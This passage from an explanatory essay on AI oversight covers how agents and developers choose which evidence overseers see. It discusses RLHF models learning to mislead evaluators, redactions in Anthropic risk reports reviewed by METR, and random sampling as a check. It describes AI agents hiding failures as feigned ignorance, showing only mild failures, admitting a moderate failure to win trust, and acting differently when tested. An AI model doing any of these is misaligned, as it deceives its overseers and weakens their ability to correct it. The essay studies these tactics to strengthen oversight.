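Overseers rarely get feedback that would make them more sceptical, because they may never find out what an AI left out. They also have less reason to be suspicious of an omission if the AI might simply not know. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a developer has never measured its agent's rate. If the developers that know their rates are 4 and 5 stay silent, a customer who reasons perfectly should estimate a silent developer's rate at about 3.4. Both developers benefit because the customer can't distinguish them from developers that never measured. AI systems often don't know about their own failures, so a dishonest one can likewise pass off a deliberate omission as ignorance.

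### When training rewards being convincing

Training could lead an AI to choose misleading examples even if nobody intended it. In the earlier example, an overseer deducts up to 10 points from an agent's rating, depending on how likely she thinks severe failures are. The agent scores 0 if it shows her a severe failure. Showing her a minor one instead earns it 8.2 if she reads the example literally and 9.2 if she assumes the agent is a helpful teacher. Training that reinforces whatever earns high ratings would therefore teach the agent to show minor failures, and a trusting overseer would reward it more.

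There is some evidence that approval can have this effect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained language models to answer questions and write programs, and found that an imperfect reward led the models to exploit evaluators' weaknesses and persuade them even when the answers were wrong.

They also tried rewarding models only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. Nothing in this training rewarded good explanations, so the explanations were often unconvincing, and evaluators tended to say they were unsure. Rewarding correctness alone can therefore produce an AI that is right but teaches badly. A reward for teaching would have to compare what the overseer believes afterwards with the truth, which requires test cases with known answers. The models were from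 2024, so the results can't show how often current models mislead people this way.

Talking with the AI doesn't solve the problem either, because, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, agentic interpretability depends on a cooperative model.

### When the developer chooses what people see

The developer of an AI also selects evidence about it. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the catastrophic risks from its models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, read a fuller internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of Anthropic's claim that its models had a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody intended. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far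 from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

So someone who read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much. That doesn't show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. The public report included some bad news. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, discusses one example, an eleven-month gap in classifiers relevant to chemical and biological weapons. Disclosure also has downsides that the five developers in the example didn't face. When METR later assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026),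 Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers go faster. If that was the real reason, a reader who assumed that every redaction hid the worst possible news would be too pessimistic.

Even an accurate summary can leave the wrong impression. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares what the public and private versions of the August report said about how much AI was speeding up research. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put its central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public wording was consistent with the central estimate, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But a reader who expected the most helpful wording would expect 1.97 to be described as "about 2", and so could easily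 have imagined something like 1.5.

METR can't publish what a company redacts, but it can say whether the redactions matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. METR's October assessment instead described the important redactions as far as it could. Readers can tell the two cases apart, although in the second they have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa quotes it.

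### What scepticism costs

If a selector's motives are unclear, an overseer could decide to believe only what the examples prove. After seeing a minor failure, she would rule nothing out. After a moderate one, she would rule out only that all the agent's failures are minor. This protects her from a self-serving agent, but she learns less from an honest one.

The table compares three ways of reading one failure. It uses the same scoring as before, converted to percentages, and higher is better. The honest agent chooses which failure to show for a literal reader with α = 1, and the self-serving agent always shows its mildest failure.

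| Reader | Honest agent | Self-serving agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 48% | 33% |
| Literal | 55% | 30% |
| Pedagogical | 57% | 23% |

Which reader does best depends on how many agents are honest. On average, the sceptic scores highest if fewer than about 42% are honest, the literal reader if the share is between about 42% and 86%, and the pedagogical reader if it is higher. The pedagogical reader needs such a high share because it does only slightly better than the literal reader when the agent is honest and much worse when it isn't.

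These figures give equal weight to overconfidence about a harmless agent and about a dangerous one. An overseer who worries more about severe failures should demand more evidence of honesty before trusting an agent. But however many minor failures an agent chooses to show a sceptic, she will still see only a 33% chance that all its failures are minor, and may keep restricting a safe agent.

She could instead judge the agent's honesty and its failures together, as the suspicious explorer does in the model by Ransom and colleagues. Suppose she thinks the agent is equally likely to be honest or self-serving. If it shows a minor failure, her belief in its honesty falls to 32%, and she assigns a probability of 25% to severe failures. If it shows a moderate one, she concludes that it is honest, because a self-serving agent would have shown something milder. She then treats the example as one a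 helpful teacher would choose, and assigns a probability of 27% to severe failures.

A cleverer agent could exploit this. If it has severe failures, it can admit to a moderate one, which barely raises her suspicion of severe failures but convinces her that it is honest. She will then trust whatever it shows her next. So an unflattering example is good evidence of honesty only if the agent couldn't have expected to gain from showing it.

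### Letting the overseer draw the examples

When the overseer picks failures at random from complete records, she knows the selection rule, and the agent's motives no longer affect what she sees. Suppose again that each kind of failure the agent makes is equally common. If she draws five and all are minor, she can be 97% confident that the agent makes only minor failures. If the agent had chosen the five minor failures, a sceptic would have been only 33% confident of this.

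This works only if the records are complete, and some are easy to miss. Anthropic's earlier scan missed one of the four break-ins and overlooked some relevant transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found these transcripts only while assembling material to share with METR. The outside request helped because it made the company go back to the records, even though the company still collected them itself.

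An outside evaluator can also choose more of what it examines. For its October assessment, METR worked from records and interviews, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. A newer arrangement, announced on October 15, gives six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, according to a Japanese news report (Kanehiro Akinai, 2026). They can look for evidence themselves instead of relying on what the company thinks to send.

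Choosing the examples herself doesn't help an overseer if the AI behaves differently when it expects someone to check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. The overseer can reduce this problem by picking examples from ordinary jobs the AI has already finished, provided it couldn't tell beforehand which ones she would check.

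She may still need the agent's help to find rare failures, and she can use her own sample to check how far to trust it. Before drawing any jobs herself, she could ask it for the worst failure it has found. If it shows her a typo and she then finds a report that went to the wrong team, the agent either missed that failure or withheld it. In both cases, she should be less ready to assume that it has shown her the worst. She also now has some of the feedback that receivers in the disclosure games needed to become sceptical enough.
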